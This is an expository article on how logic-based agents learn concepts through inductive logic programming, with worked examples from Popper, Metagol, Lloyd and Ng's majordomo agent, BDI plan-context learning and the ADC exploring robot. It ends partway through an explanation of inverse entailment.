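# How logic-based agents learn concepts from experience, and what the learned rules show about their reasoning

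## How a concept is learned in logic

A logic-based agent is a robot or computer program that represents information as statements in a formal logic and draws conclusions from them to choose its actions. Programmers can write these statements by hand, but an agent can also learn some of them by recording its observations and searching for general rules that explain them. Inductive logic programming (ILP), which the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton founded as a field in 1991, is the branch of machine learning that studies this search. ILP produces rules that people can read, while most machine learning fits numbers to tables of data. Researchers often cite this readability as a reason to use ILP.

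The learned rules have the same form as the agent's other statements, so the agent can add them to its knowledge and use them in later reasoning and learning. The concepts an agent can learn this way depend on its initial vocabulary. What its rules show about it depends on whether it reasons with them or someone wrote them afterwards to describe its behaviour.

### Facts, rules and beliefs

The vocabulary consists of predicates. A predicate is a symbol for a property of an object, such as ball(X), or for a relation between objects, such as on(X,Y). Capital letters are variables and small letters name particular objects. A predicate applied to named objects is a fact: on(a,b) means that a is on b. A rule has a head and a body, and it means that the head holds whenever every condition in the body holds. Logic programmers write the head first:

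```
unstable(X) ← on(X,Y), ball(Y)
```

In English, the rule is that X is unstable if X is on some Y and Y is a ball. A concept is a predicate together with the rules that define when it applies, so a learner that adopts this rule has acquired a crude concept of instability. A belief is a fact or rule that the agent holds to be true and uses to choose actions. The agent's belief base is the set of beliefs it holds at a given time.

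An ILP task has three ingredients. Background knowledge, B, contains the facts and rules that the agent has before it starts to learn the concept. The positive examples, E⁺, are facts that the concept should yield, and the negative examples, E⁻, are facts that it should not. The learner looks for a hypothesis H, a candidate set of rules, such that

```
B ∪ H ⊨ e   for every e in E⁺
B ∪ H ⊭ e   for every e in E⁻
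```

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". A set of statements entails a fact if the fact is true in every situation where all the statements are true. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022), an introduction to the field, calls a hypothesis complete if it meets the first condition and consistent if it meets the second. Most ILP systems also make the closed-world assumption, under which anything the agent cannot prove counts as false, so the agent does not need to store the fact that a box is not a ball.

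Suppose that a robot has watched four objects, each resting on something else.

| Object | Colour | Rested on | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blue | p, a box | stayed |
| b | red | q, a ball | fell |
| c | blue | r, a box | stayed |
| d | red | s, a ball | fell |

The background knowledge contains on(a,p), on(b,q), on(c,r) and on(d,s), along with box(p), ball(q), box(r), ball(s), red(b) and red(d). The positive examples are unstable(b) and unstable(d), and the negative examples are unstable(a) and unstable(c).

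A very simple hypothesis is unstable(X) ← on(X,Y). Substituting b for X and q for Y turns the condition into on(b,q), which is in B, so unstable(b) follows. The same kind of substitution works for d, but also for a and c, since they too rest on something. The rule is therefore complete but inconsistent, because it covers the negatives a and c as well as the positives b and d. If ball(Y) is added to the body, the rule no longer yields unstable(a), because the only available Y for a is p, and B does not contain ball(p). Object c is excluded in the same way. The longer rule still entails both positives, so it solves the task.

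The logical learner had only the separate predicates on and ball, and it combined them into "rests on a ball" by having them share the variable Y. A learner that reads tables would need a column headed "rests on a ball", which a designer would have to think of in advance.

The agent then encounters a new object, g, resting on a ball, t. It adds on(g,t) and ball(t) to its belief base, substitutes g for X and t for Y, and derives unstable(g), although it has never seen g fall. It can act on this belief about g, for instance by not stacking anything on it. The inference is valid, but the belief can still be false if a premise is false, for example if the robot's camera has mistaken a cube for a ball. The closed-world assumption can also cause errors. If g rests on a cone, the rule doesn't apply, and the agent will treat g as stable even though it has no experience of cones.

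### Why the examples do not settle the concept

Both objects that fell were red, and the other two were not. So the rule unstable(X) ← red(X) also covers both positive examples and neither negative one, and it has only one condition, while the ball rule has two.

Golem, a learner from 1990, produces another candidate. It starts from pairs of examples and finds the most specific rule that covers both. It lines up the matching facts about b and d, keeps what they share, and replaces each pair of differing names with a variable, always using the same variable for the same pair. The pair b and d becomes X, and the pair q and s becomes Y. The result is unstable(X) ← on(X,Y), ball(Y), red(X), which requires X to be both red and on a ball. The list unstable(b), unstable(d) also meets the formal definition of a hypothesis, but it is useless for g because it doesn't generalise beyond the examples.

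These hypotheses all fit the four objects that the robot has seen, but they classify new objects differently. For example, only the ball rule classifies a blue object on a ball as unstable. The robot therefore needs something other than the examples to choose among the hypotheses.

Language bias helps by limiting in advance which predicates and forms of rule a hypothesis may use. Leaving colour out of the permitted predicates excludes the red rule, and forbidding the names of particular objects excludes the bare list. Designers most commonly write such limits as mode declarations, which specify the predicates that may appear in a head or a body, how often, and with what types of argument. They can also use metarules, templates such as P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B), in which the learner replaces P, Q and R with actual predicates. With either method, the designer supplies part of the answer. Leaving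 out colour is fine if it has nothing to do with falling, but if red paint happens to be slippery, an agent without the predicate red can never find out. Cropper and Dumančić consider choosing this bias one of the main obstacles to wider use of ILP, since a weak bias makes the search intractable and a strong one may exclude the right rule.

Most learners also prefer short hypotheses. They usually measure length in literals, counting the head and each condition as one. The ball rule has three literals and the red rule has two, so this preference favours the red rule, which is the wrong choice if, as most people would assume, the ball rule is correct. The bare list also has two literals, but it grows by one with every further object that falls, while the rules stay the same length. Brevity therefore begins to favour generalisation as examples accumulate. Still, the preference is less well justified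 than its popularity suggests. Cropper and Dumančić cite a distinction that Pedro Domingos drew in 1999 between two principles. The first is to choose the simpler of two hypotheses if both will do equally well on unseen cases, which is hardly controversial. Most ILP systems rely on the second, which is that if two hypotheses do equally well on the training examples, the simpler one will probably do better on unseen cases. Domingos argued that this second principle, taken literally, is provably and empirically false.

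That leaves further experience, which an agent that can act is better placed to get than a program with a fixed set of data. If the robot puts a blue object on a ball and it falls, the red rule misses a positive example, and so does Golem's cautious rule. A hypothesis with two rules, under which an object is unstable if it is red or if it is on a ball, would survive this trial, but a red object that stays put on a box would rule it out. These two trials can rule out hypotheses that no number of red objects falling off balls could, although they separate only hypotheses that the agent's vocabulary can express.

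Experience can also produce exceptions, which the rules used so far handle badly because adding a statement never removes a conclusion. Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming that allows conclusions to be withdrawn. Its rules may contain conditions of the form "not p", which hold if the program cannot prove p. For example, flies(X) ← bird(X), not penguin(X) means that birds fly by default, with penguins as the exception. An agent given only the fact that Doris is a bird concludes that she flies, and it withdraws the conclusion when it learns that she is a penguin. An ASP solver computes answer sets, which are collections of facts that satisfy all the rules and in which every fact is supported by some rule. A program may have one answer set, several or none. The pair of rules p ← not q and q ← not p, for instance, has two, one containing p and the other q. Some learners,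 notably the ILASP family of systems, produce ASP rules as hypotheses and so can learn defaults together with their exceptions.

### How a learner searches

The four-object world is small enough to search by hand, but few others are. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2025) describes a learner with eight predicates for simple facts about lists and numbers. Even if each rule has at most four literals and four variables, the learner can form at least 3,183,545 different rules. Any subset of these rules can be a hypothesis, so there are at least 2 to the power of 3,183,545 hypotheses, too many for any program to test one at a time.

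The solution is to order hypotheses by generality. One hypothesis is more general than another if everything that follows from the second also follows from the first. The rule unstable(X) ← on(X,Y) is more general than the version with ball(Y) added, because whatever rests on a ball rests on something. The longer rule is a specialisation of the shorter one. No algorithm can decide in general whether one rule entails another, so learners usually rely on subsumption, a test of the rules' form that Gordon Plotkin introduced in 1971. The test treats each rule as a set of literals. Rule C₁ subsumes rule C₂ if some substitution θ of terms for variables turns C₁ into a subset of C₂, written C₁θ ⊆ C₂. In the example, no variable needs to change, since the literals of the short rule all appear in the long one. The test always terminates, but it can be slow in the worst case.

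Because hypotheses are ordered by generality, one failure can rule out many of them. If a hypothesis covers a negative example, so does every generalisation of it, and if it misses a positive example, so does every specialisation. Older systems used this while refining one rule at a time, some by adding conditions to a general rule and others by loosening a specific one. Progol, from 1995, combined elements of both approaches. It used inverse entailment to build the most specific rule that explains one example, then searched that rule's generalisations.

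Popper, a system that Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel published in 2021, uses failed hypotheses to narrow its search. *Inductive logic programming at 30*, a review by Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), describes the search as a loop of three stages. Before the loop begins, Popper writes an ASP program in which each answer set encodes one hypothesis. In the generate stage, a solver finds an answer set. In the test stage, Popper runs the hypothesis against the examples. If the hypothesis fails, Popper uses the failure in the constrain stage to add a constraint to the ASP program. The constraint rules out generalisations of the failed hypothesis, specialisations of it, or both. Then the loop starts again.

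With colour excluded, Popper might proceed as follows on the falling objects. It tries unstable(X) ← ball(X). None of the four objects was itself a ball, so the rule misses both positives, and Popper discards it along with every longer rule that includes ball(X). It then tries unstable(X) ← on(X,Y), which wrongly covers a. Popper discards that rule and every hypothesis that combines it with other rules, because adding rules cannot remove the false conclusion about a. It keeps the rule's specialisations, since the rule did cover b and d. One of them adds ball(Y) and passes. Because Popper tries smaller hypotheses first, it would have stopped earlier, at the red rule, if the designer had left red in the vocabulary, and it would have proved that nothing shorter fits.

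More recent versions of Popper have a fourth stage, which Cropper and colleagues describe in the preprocessing paper. Popper saves any hypothesis that covers at least one positive example and no negatives, then looks for the smallest union of saved hypotheses that covers all the positives. A rule that misses some positives may still be useful in a larger hypothesis, so Popper can now prune its specialisations only if the rule covers no positives.

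Other researchers now use Popper as a component. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses it to learn a table of how relations combine, where the entry compose(r₁,r₂,r₃) means that r₁ followed by r₂ amounts to r₃. The method then uses the table to check a large language model's reasoning steps while the model runs. The table is the hypothesis here, and it consists of facts without variables, which the definition of the task allows.

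### Inventing predicates

The description so far assumes that the background knowledge contains suitable predicates. When it does not, a learner may add a predicate of its own to make the learned rules possible, shorter or more accurate. This is called predicate invention.

The textbook case is grandparent. Suppose that the background knowledge has only mother and father. A learner confined to these needs four rules, one for each combination:

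```
grandparent(X,Z) ← mother(X,Y), mother(Y,Z)
grandparent(X,Z) ← mother(X,Y), father(Y,Z)
grandparent(X,Z) ← father(X,Y), mother(Y,Z)
grandparent(X,Z) ← father(X,Y), father(Y,Z)
```

A learner that can invent a predicate finds this instead:

```
inv(X,Y) ← father(X,Y)
inv(X,Y) ← mother(X,Y)
grandparent(X,Z) ← inv(X,Y), inv(Y,Z)
```

The program with inv uses seven literals instead of twelve and derives the same grandparent relationships. A human reader immediately interprets inv as "parent", but the learner has only the symbol and its definition.

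Inventing a predicate shortens the program here because the new predicate appears twice in one rule, which would otherwise have to be written out for each combination of alternatives. In other cases, invention makes the program longer. Suppose the robot finds that objects fall off cylinders as well as balls. Two separate rules take six literals, while using an invented predicate for "ball or cylinder" takes seven: three for the rule that uses it and two for each half of its definition. A learner that minimizes literals would not form anything like a concept of roundness until a fourth kind of round object appeared, or until the agent needed the same idea elsewhere, such as in learning what rolls.

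Inventing a predicate is difficult for a machine because the missing predicate does not appear in the examples. Stefan Kramer wrote in 1995 that a learner has to decide when to invent a symbol, how many arguments to give it, and how to judge whether it is worth keeping. Some systems require the user to declare the number and types of arguments beforehand, which Cropper and Dumančić say "rather defeats the point". Metagol, an influential system of the 2010s, uses rule templates called metarules. Given the chain template P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B), it can define a relation that drops three elements from a list by inventing a relation that drops two and chaining it with one that drops one. The user no longer has to describe the new predicate but still has to supply the template. In a 2021 review, Cropper and colleagues concluded that many systems could barely invent predicates, and that those that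 could mostly needed this sort of guidance.

An agent that learns one concept after another can keep the predicates it invents and reuse them. In a 2014 experiment, Dianhuan Lin and colleagues gave a version of Metagol 17 string-editing tasks. It solved the easy ones first and added their solutions, including the invented predicates, to its background knowledge. It then solved three tasks that it could not solve when it learned each one separately. However, its vocabulary keeps growing, and every added predicate enlarges the space that the learner must search for the next concept. A later system, Forgetgol, therefore discards some of what it has learned.

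### Noise, scale and running time

The strict definition of the task allows no errors. If somebody had steadied an object on a ball so that it stayed, the ball rule would cover a negative example and fail. Working systems therefore relax the definition and minimise a cost function. The version of Popper that Cropper and colleagues use for preprocessing minimises the number of misclassified examples first and uses the number of literals only to break ties, so it will lengthen a hypothesis as far as the limits allow to get one more example right. *HyDI* (2026), which pairs a neural network with Popper to classify chemical compounds, uses a cost function that weighs literals against false positives and false negatives. With that kind of function, a learner can misclassify one odd example and keep the simple rule. *HyDI* cites Popper's tolerance of noise and its record on large domains as the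 reasons for choosing it.

Mislabelled examples are easier to handle than errors in the background knowledge, which most systems treat as correct. Errors in background knowledge are the more serious problem for an agent, because its facts about objects come from cameras and other sensors. If a robot records a cube as a ball, the error corrupts every rule that mentions balls. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna still list noisy background knowledge as an open challenge.

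Recent work has reduced running time by removing duplicate rules from the search. For example, unstable(X) ← on(X,Y), ball(Y) and unstable(X) ← on(X,Z), ball(Z) are the same rule with a different letter, and a rule with several such variables can be written in many ways. *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* (Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo, 2025) proves that recognising these duplicates is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same shape, a problem with no known fast general solution. The paper instead uses a quick test that removes many duplicates and always leaves at least one copy of each rule. In the best cases, this test cut Popper's solving time from over an hour to 17 seconds.

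Learners also waste time on rules that could not be useful whatever the examples were. Shrinker, the program in the preprocessing paper, spends ten seconds searching the background knowledge for combinations that can never hold, such as a number that is both odd and even, and for conditions that others already imply. The tests covered 419 tasks, including visual puzzles, the rules of games and drug design, with a one-hour limit for each. Learning became significantly faster on 178 of them, by 20 minutes on average, and slower on 18, by about a second. Under a longer limit, the time for one task fell from ten hours to 33 seconds. Accuracy went up on 15 tasks and down on 24, which the paper attributes mainly to a quirk in how Popper writes rules.

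These gains are large, but on more than half of the tasks the time did not differ significantly. The method also relies on the closed-world assumption, which is a problem for an agent that is still collecting facts. In the four-object world everything on a ball is red, so a program like Shrinker would treat red(X) as redundant in any rule that already requires X to be on a ball, and would discard Golem's cautious rule. That is correct for the four objects but wrong once the robot finds a blue object on a ball, so an agent would have to repeat the preprocessing as its experience grew. The guarantees also cover only rules without "not", so they do not extend to learners of defaults and exceptions.

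Those learners also have trouble with scale. ASP solvers generally start by replacing every variable with every object it could stand for, so the number of objects has to be finite and preferably small, and continuous quantities such as distance and weight fit badly. ILASP also writes out every permitted rule before it starts, which makes long rules impractical. *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025) reports a toy task with three background rules, one positive example and four negatives, on which ILASP4 needed 1.56 seconds and the paper's own learner about 0.005 seconds. This comparison is weak evidence, because it covers only one toy task and the two programs look for slightly different kinds of minimal answer. The new learner's running time also tended to rise with the amount of background knowledge and the number of negative examples, which matters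 more because an agent accumulates both as it operates.

Neural versions of ILP can also learn concepts. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which they cope better with noisy data and run more efficiently on large tasks than traditional systems do. However, Cropper and Dumančić call it a common misconception that ordinary ILP cannot handle mislabelled examples. Neural systems have a clearer advantage with uncertain facts, since a system such as ∂ILP can give ball(q) a value between 0 and 1, while Popper must treat it as either true or false. The evidence on scale is mixed, because ∂ILP ran into memory problems when there were many objects.

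A later design, the Neural Logic Machine, eased the memory problem. He and colleagues build on it with a system that learns a series of concepts over one shared store of intermediate predicates. The system learned new tasks faster by reusing predicates from earlier ones. Lin's group did something similar with Metagol, but with the large difference that a person could inspect the definitions of Metagol's invented predicates. The rules that a Neural Logic Machine learns are spread across the weights of a network, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a human reader cannot extract them.

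## An agent whose beliefs are learned definitions

Popper and Metagol return rules to a user, but an agent has to keep what it learns and act on it. John Lloyd of the Australian National University and Kee Siong Ng of the research centre National ICT Australia designed an agent that does this. In their 2007 workshop paper, *Reflections on Agent Beliefs*, they proposed that every belief should be the definition of a function, and that the agent should learn some of these definitions while it operates.

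### Beliefs as function definitions

A function gives one value for each thing it is applied to. A predicate is a function whose value is either true or false, so the rule about unstable objects becomes this definition:

```
unstable(X) = if X is on some Y and Y is a ball then true
              else false
```

The last line states the closed-world assumption. Lloyd and Ng show how to convert any set of ordinary rules for a predicate this way, with one "if" line for each rule. Other functions can return numbers, television programmes or probabilities.

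A belief can also begin with operators, which logicians call modalities, that indicate whose belief it is and when it held. The operator B_i means "agent i believes that", and "last" means "at the last time step". They can be combined, so "last B_j B_i" in front of a definition means that one time step ago agent j believed that agent i believed the definition.

A designer can write a definition in any form, but the learned ones are all decision lists:

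```
f(X) = if p1(X) then v1
       else if p2(X) then v2
       ...
       else v0
```

The agent checks the conditions from the top and returns the value next to the first one that holds. If none holds, it returns the default, v0, so it has an answer even for objects unlike any it has met.

### Why an agent needs definitions

Lloyd and Ng base their argument for this form on the purpose of beliefs, which they say is to select actions. They assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the agent picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. There are usually far too many states for the agent to store the probability of every outcome of every action in each one.

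The designer therefore describes states by a few features. Evidence features, e₁ to eₙ, pick out what matters for choosing an action, and result features pick out what matters for judging the outcome. From experience the agent learns a transition function, which gives the probability of each combination of result values, r, after an action a. Its policy is then

```
policy(s) = the action a that maximises
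            Σ_r P(r | e₁(s), ..., eₙ(s), a) × utility(r)
```

The features, transition function, utility and policy are all functions. According to Lloyd and Ng, the definitions of these functions are the only beliefs about its environment that the agent needs to act rationally. Their argument shows that function definitions are enough for this kind of agent. It is a weaker argument against ordinary rules, because Lloyd and Ng's conversion shows that rules can define any true-or-false feature equally well.

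*An Architecture for Rational Agents*, an earlier paper by Lloyd and Sears, gives a numerical example of an agent that recommends television programmes. Its evidence features are whether the user likes the programme, whether the user's diary is free, and whether the user is willing to watch at that hour. The utility is 1 if the agent recommends a programme that the user intends to watch or stays silent about one that the user does not, 0.4 for an unwanted recommendation, and 0 for a missed one. The table shows four of the eight combinations of evidence, with probabilities that Lloyd and Sears chose as plausible.

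| Likes it | Diary free | Acceptable hour | Chance user will watch | Utility of recommending | Utility of not recommending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| yes | no | yes | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

In the first row, recommending the programme is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. Over all eight combinations, the best policy is to recommend a programme if the user likes it and is free, whatever the hour. The hour does not affect the policy because Lloyd and Sears suppose that the agent has learned an inaccurate definition of acceptable hours and that the user often watches outside them, and the transition probabilities compensate for this false belief.

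The resulting policy is a short, readable rule, but it leaves out much of the reasoning behind it. In the second row, the value of recommending is only 0.04 higher than that of staying silent. If the user rated an unwanted recommendation at 0.3 instead of 0.4, the value of recommending would fall to 0.58 and the agent would stay silent. To see how close the decision was, a reader needs the probabilities and utilities as well as the policy.

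Learning a new definition also affects the agent's other beliefs. The agent calculates transition probabilities from counts of past outcomes, which it groups by the feature values that held at the time. If it changes its definition of what the user likes, it has to re-evaluate the affected cases and regroup their counts under their new feature values.

### Generating the conditions

Lloyd and Ng call gaining a belief "belief acquisition". It starts from training examples of the form "for every X, if p(X) then f(X) = v". The condition p can pick out a single object, as in ordinary ILP, or a group, so one example could state that Alice likes all documentaries. The learner searches for a decision list that fits the examples as well as possible.

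The designer supplies two sets of predicates. The training predicate language contains the conditions that may appear in examples. The hypothesis predicate language is a language bias and contains the conditions that may appear in the learned definition.

A hypothesis language can be too large to list, so the designer writes a small grammar for it, called a predicate rewrite system. Lloyd and Ng illustrate this with a majordomo, an agent that manages a household and recommends programmes for Alice, Bob and Cathy to watch together. It has to learn the function group_likes, which is true of programmes that suit all three as a group. A simplified grammar for the conditions is:

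```
top → and3(top, top, top)
top → or2(top, top)
top → B_i likes              (i = a, b or c)
top → sometime B_i likes     (i = a, b or c)
```

Here a, b and c stand for Alice, Bob and Cathy, and "sometime" means "at some time in the past". The predicate top is the weakest condition, since it is true of everything. Each line of the grammar allows the learner to replace one occurrence of top with the expression on the right. The function and3 requires all three of its conditions to hold, and or2 requires at least one of its two. Because these functions take whole predicates as inputs, the grammar needs a higher-order logic, which allows functions of functions. One series of replacements is:

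```
top
and3(top, top, top)
and3(B_c likes, top, top)
and3(B_c likes, or2(top, top), top)
and3(B_c likes, or2(B_a likes, top), top)
and3(B_c likes, or2(B_a likes, B_b likes), top)
```

The last line means that Cathy and at least one of Alice and Bob like the programme. The remaining top adds no requirement. Replacements in this grammar never make a condition cover more programmes, so the learner moves from general conditions to specific ones, as some ILP systems do. The fourth and fifth lines cover the same programmes as the third, so a learner that abandoned any step without an immediate gain would never reach the sixth line.

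This grammar generates infinitely many conditions, but none mentions a programme's length, the time of day, or somebody disliking a programme, so the majordomo cannot learn a rule that depends on these things. In a later paper, *Probabilistic and Logical Beliefs*, Lloyd and Ng say that the designer usually has to choose the general form of the features before deployment, and the agent then learns the precise definitions.

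### Updating, revising and learning

The same algorithm can store facts or generalise from them, depending on the hypothesis language. Suppose that the agent needs a television guide. One training example says that the programme on the channel ABC at 8.30 pm on 20 July 2004 is *The Bill*. If the hypothesis language contains only predicates of the form "X equals this date, time and channel", the learned definition has one line for each example:

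```
tv_guide(X) = if X = (20 July 2004, 8.30 pm, ABC) then The Bill
              else if X = (21 July 2004, 7.30 pm, WIN) then Seinfeld
              ...
              else a blank entry
```

For any slot outside the list, the agent returns the blank entry. Like the bare list of unstable objects, this definition does not generalise. A television guide does not need to generalise, because knowing the programme in one slot helps little in predicting the programme in another.

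For a function such as likes, the designer would include predicates for genre or words in the title and leave out those that single out one broadcast. The learner then has to describe groups of programmes, so its definition also applies to programmes nobody has rated.

Revision lies between these two cases. Lloyd and Ng's later paper contains a sequence of beliefs about Alice's tastes that an agent acquired step by step from real data. The values in these beliefs are the probabilities that she likes a programme.

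| Time | Definition of likes for Alice |
|---|---|
| Three steps ago | 0.5 for every programme |
| Two steps ago | documentary 1.0; drama 0.2; otherwise the previous definition |
| One step ago | documentary 0.9; film 0.75; otherwise the previous definition |
| Now | title "NFL Football" 1.0; "sport" in the title 0.7; otherwise the previous definition |

Suppose a new drama's title doesn't mention sport. Neither of the two latest definitions has a line for it, so the agent uses the one from two steps ago, which gives 0.2. For a documentary, the agent gets 0.9, because the newer line takes precedence over the older value of 1.0. The old definition stays in the belief base as a belief about the past.

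This method lets the agent reuse earlier learning, but the chain of definitions can grow with each step, and a person checking one current belief may have to read the whole chain. Lloyd and Ng also claim to capture only some aspects of belief revision, and their examples do not test how the agent should choose between conflicting beliefs of equal standing.

### The majordomo's conclusion about a new programme

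The majordomo gets its initial beliefs about the tastes of Alice, Bob and Cathy from their personal agents rather than by observing the three people itself. Each agent has already learned a definition of likes for its user, and the majordomo has access to these definitions. A belief such as "B_m B_a likes(X) = ...", where m is the majordomo, is therefore only as accurate as the definition Alice's agent learned.

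The training examples name particular programmes and say whether the group likes them, for instance that group_likes is true of P1 and false of P2. Lloyd and Ng give this as a typical definition that the majordomo might acquire:

```
group_likes(X) =
  if and3(sometime B_a likes, B_b likes, B_c likes)(X) then true
  else if and3(B_c likes, or2(B_a likes, B_b likes), top)(X) then true
  else false
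```

The first condition holds if Alice liked the programme at some time in the past and Bob and Cathy like it now. The second is the condition constructed above.

Suppose a new film suits Alice and Bob but not Cathy. The majordomo applies each person's definition of likes to the film and gets true, true and false. Both conditions in the group's definition require Cathy to like the film, so that definition returns false. The majordomo now believes that the group does not like the film, which was not in its training examples, and presumably will not recommend it. If Bob and Cathy had liked the film, the second condition would have held and the group's definition would have returned true.

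Because the definition is readable, a person can see two things that no single recommendation would reveal. The first is that Cathy has a veto, while Alice and Bob do not. The second is that the first condition is redundant, because the second condition holds whenever Bob and Cathy both like a programme. Alice's past tastes therefore never affect the outcome, although Lloyd and Ng introduced the operator for past times to allow that sort of compromise. They wrote the definition as an illustration, so the redundancy is not evidence of how well their learner works.

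This work is best read as a detailed design, because there is little evidence about the learner itself. Lloyd and Sears said they had not yet fully implemented belief acquisition. In a later paper, *Reflections on Agent Beliefs*, Lloyd and Ng say they have implemented everything the paper describes, and that for most applications the agent could compute with its beliefs fast enough to select actions in real time. They give no running times and do not measure the accuracy of any learned definition. They were also still extending Alkemy, their learning program, to acquire beliefs with modalities and probabilities.

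### Learning when a plan applies

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents can use their own successes and failures to learn when to adopt a plan. A BDI agent has beliefs, goals (its desires) and a library of plans written by a programmer. A plan becomes an intention when the agent commits to it. Each plan has a context, a condition that the agent's beliefs must meet before it may adopt the plan. Programmers normally write the contexts too, and a carelessly written one lets the agent start plans that cannot succeed.

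Guerra-Hernández, El Fallah-Seghrouchni and Soldano (2004) gave BDI agents a way to learn when their plans will work, using logical decision trees. A logical decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, each written as a logical condition, that ends in a prediction. Guerra-Hernández and other colleagues later built the method into JILDT, a library for Jason, which is a system for programming BDI agents.

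The lecture slides *Sistemas Multi-Agentes* (Guerra-Hernández, 2023) use a small world of blocks as an example. An agent has a plan for the goal put(X,Y), which is to move X onto Y. The plan's context is "true", so the agent considers the plan applicable in every situation. The agent's goal is to put block b on block c, which works if c has nothing on it and fails if block z is already there.

After each attempt, the agent records the plan, the beliefs it held and whether it succeeded. A failure also starts the learning process. The agent's background knowledge says that a block is clear if nothing is on it, and the language bias offers clear(X) and clear(Y) among the candidate conditions. One success and one failure are enough to show how the learner chooses between these two:

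| Position of z | clear(b) | clear(c) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the table | true | true | success |
| on c | true | false | failure |

The learner chooses the condition with the highest information gain, the one that most reduces uncertainty about the outcome. With one success and one failure, the uncertainty is one bit. The condition clear(X) removes none of it, because b was clear both times, while clear(Y) removes all of it. The new context is therefore clear(Y), and the agent will adopt the plan only if nothing is on the destination. Since Y is a variable, the rule also applies to blocks the agent has never tried to use.

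This learned condition shows more about the agent's choices than a single definition does in Lloyd and Ng's design, where a feature such as *likes* affects the action only through probabilities and utilities. The BDI agent tests the condition, which is the plan's context, before it adopts the plan.

*Jason Induction of Logical Decision Trees* (2010), by Guerra-Hernández, González-Alarcón and El Fallah-Seghrouchni, compared three agents on a simple blocks problem. The default agent kept its intentions until they failed. The learning agent used experience to reconsider when to adopt an intention. The third agent, which the paper calls single-minded, could also drop an intention when that was rational, for example if block z landed on block c after the agent had committed to the intention. The paper describes the results as "very promissory", but they are modest evidence because a simple blocks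 problem is a poor test of plans that depend on dozens of conditions. Guerra-Hernández's slides also mention differences between JILDT, the paper's program, and ACE, another program that learns logical decision trees. He suggests the differences may arise because JILDT does not prune its trees by cutting back branches that add little.

This method does not write new plans. An agent that has learned clear(Y) avoids an attempt that would fail, but b is still not on c, and the agent needs another plan that first removes z to get it there. If the agent's vocabulary cannot express the cause of a failure, the tree can only label cases with mixed outcomes with whichever outcome was more common.

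Overly strict contexts are particularly hard to correct. In *Jason Intentional Learning*, González-Alarcón, Grimaldo and Guerra-Hernández specify that the agent replaces a plan's context only if the new one is not a generalisation of the old. They reason that a looser condition would teach the agent nothing, because the plan has just failed. But if the context is too strict, the agent never tries the plan in the situations it wrongly excludes, so it gathers no evidence that the plan would have worked there. Some other BDI designs avoid this by estimating each plan's chance of success and choosing partly at random, so that the agent still sometimes tries plans it expects to fail.

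## A robot that finds concepts while exploring

In the systems described so far, a person or a failed plan determined what the agent learned about. Lloyd and Ng's majordomo received the name group_likes along with examples of it, and the BDI agent studied a plan because the plan had failed. *Automatic discovery of relational concepts by an incremental graph-based representation* (Tenorio-González and Morales, 2016) describes a robot that receives neither a target concept nor examples. The robot's system, ADC (Automatic Discovery of Concepts), records what the robot senses as it moves around, looks for arrangements of objects that recur, and induces a rule for each kind of arrangement.

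### From sensing to a smaller graph

The designer gives ADC predicates for basic objects and relations, such as wall and touches, along with some simple actions and a condition for when to stop exploring and start learning. ADC then works in a loop:

1. The robot moves, senses its surroundings and checks which predicates hold. ADC adds each object to a graph as a node and each relation as a link between nodes.
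2. When the robot meets the stopping condition, ADC searches the graph for a frequent subgraph, a pattern of nodes and links that occurs many times.
3. ADC puts the subgraph into a group of similar ones or starts a new group.
4. An ILP program induces a rule for the group, and ADC adds the rule to the background knowledge.
5. ADC replaces each instance of the pattern with a single node and returns to step 2, until it finds no more frequent subgraphs.

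ADC builds concepts out of other concepts. After the fifth step, for example, one node may stand for a whole table, so the next pattern can be a lamp on a table.

For the search in step 2, ADC uses Subdue, a program that Cook and Holder described in *Substructure Discovery Using Minimum Description Length and Background Knowledge* (1994). Subdue prefers the pattern that most shortens the description of the graph. If G is the graph and S is a subgraph, it looks for the S that minimises

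```
I(S) + I(G|S)
```

I(S) is the number of bits needed to describe the pattern, and I(G|S) is the number needed to describe the graph once a single node has replaced each instance of the pattern. The count covers the node labels, the arrangement of the links and the link labels. One graph in the paper, with six nodes and five links, takes about 62 bits.

Counting nodes and links instead of bits gives a rough idea of the effect. A three-legged stool has four nodes (a seat and three legs) and three links, or seven items. Ten stools take 70 items. With a concept of stool they take 17, which is seven for the definition and one for each stool. A single stool would take eight items with the concept and seven without it, so the concept would not save anything. Concepts save more when the pattern they define is larger or occurs more often.

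Subdue starts from single nodes and extends the most promising patterns one link at a time. It also accepts instances that differ slightly from the pattern, because sensor readings contain errors and real objects vary. Tenorio-González and Morales allowed differences of up to 30% of a pattern's size for floors of buildings and 10% for polygons and furniture.

ADC groups the subgraphs because many of them are near-duplicates. A subgraph joins a group if at least 60% of its elements are common in the group and it has at least 70% of the group's common elements. If no group qualifies, ADC compares the shapes of the graphs by counting the nodes and links it would have to add, delete or relabel to turn one into another. Shape is the second choice because a stool and a table may have graphs of the same shape, and two chairs may have graphs of different shapes.

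### From a subgraph to a rule

The paper's main example is a seat on three legs. ADC turns the subgraph into a clause with one condition for each object and each link, and invents a predicate for the head. Without an extra attribute for the seat's flatness, the clause is:

```
c(s,l1,l2,l3) ← seat(s), leg(l1), leg(l2), leg(l3),
                on(s,l1), on(s,l2), on(s,l3)
```

This clause describes one particular seat. To get a general rule, ADC passes the clauses of the whole group to Progol, which uses inverse entailment. This method rests on a rearrangement of the ILP task. If background knowledge B and a hypothesis H together entail an example e, then B and the denial of e together entail the denial of H:

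```
B ∪ {H} ⊨ e    exactly when    B ∪ {not e} ⊨ not H
```

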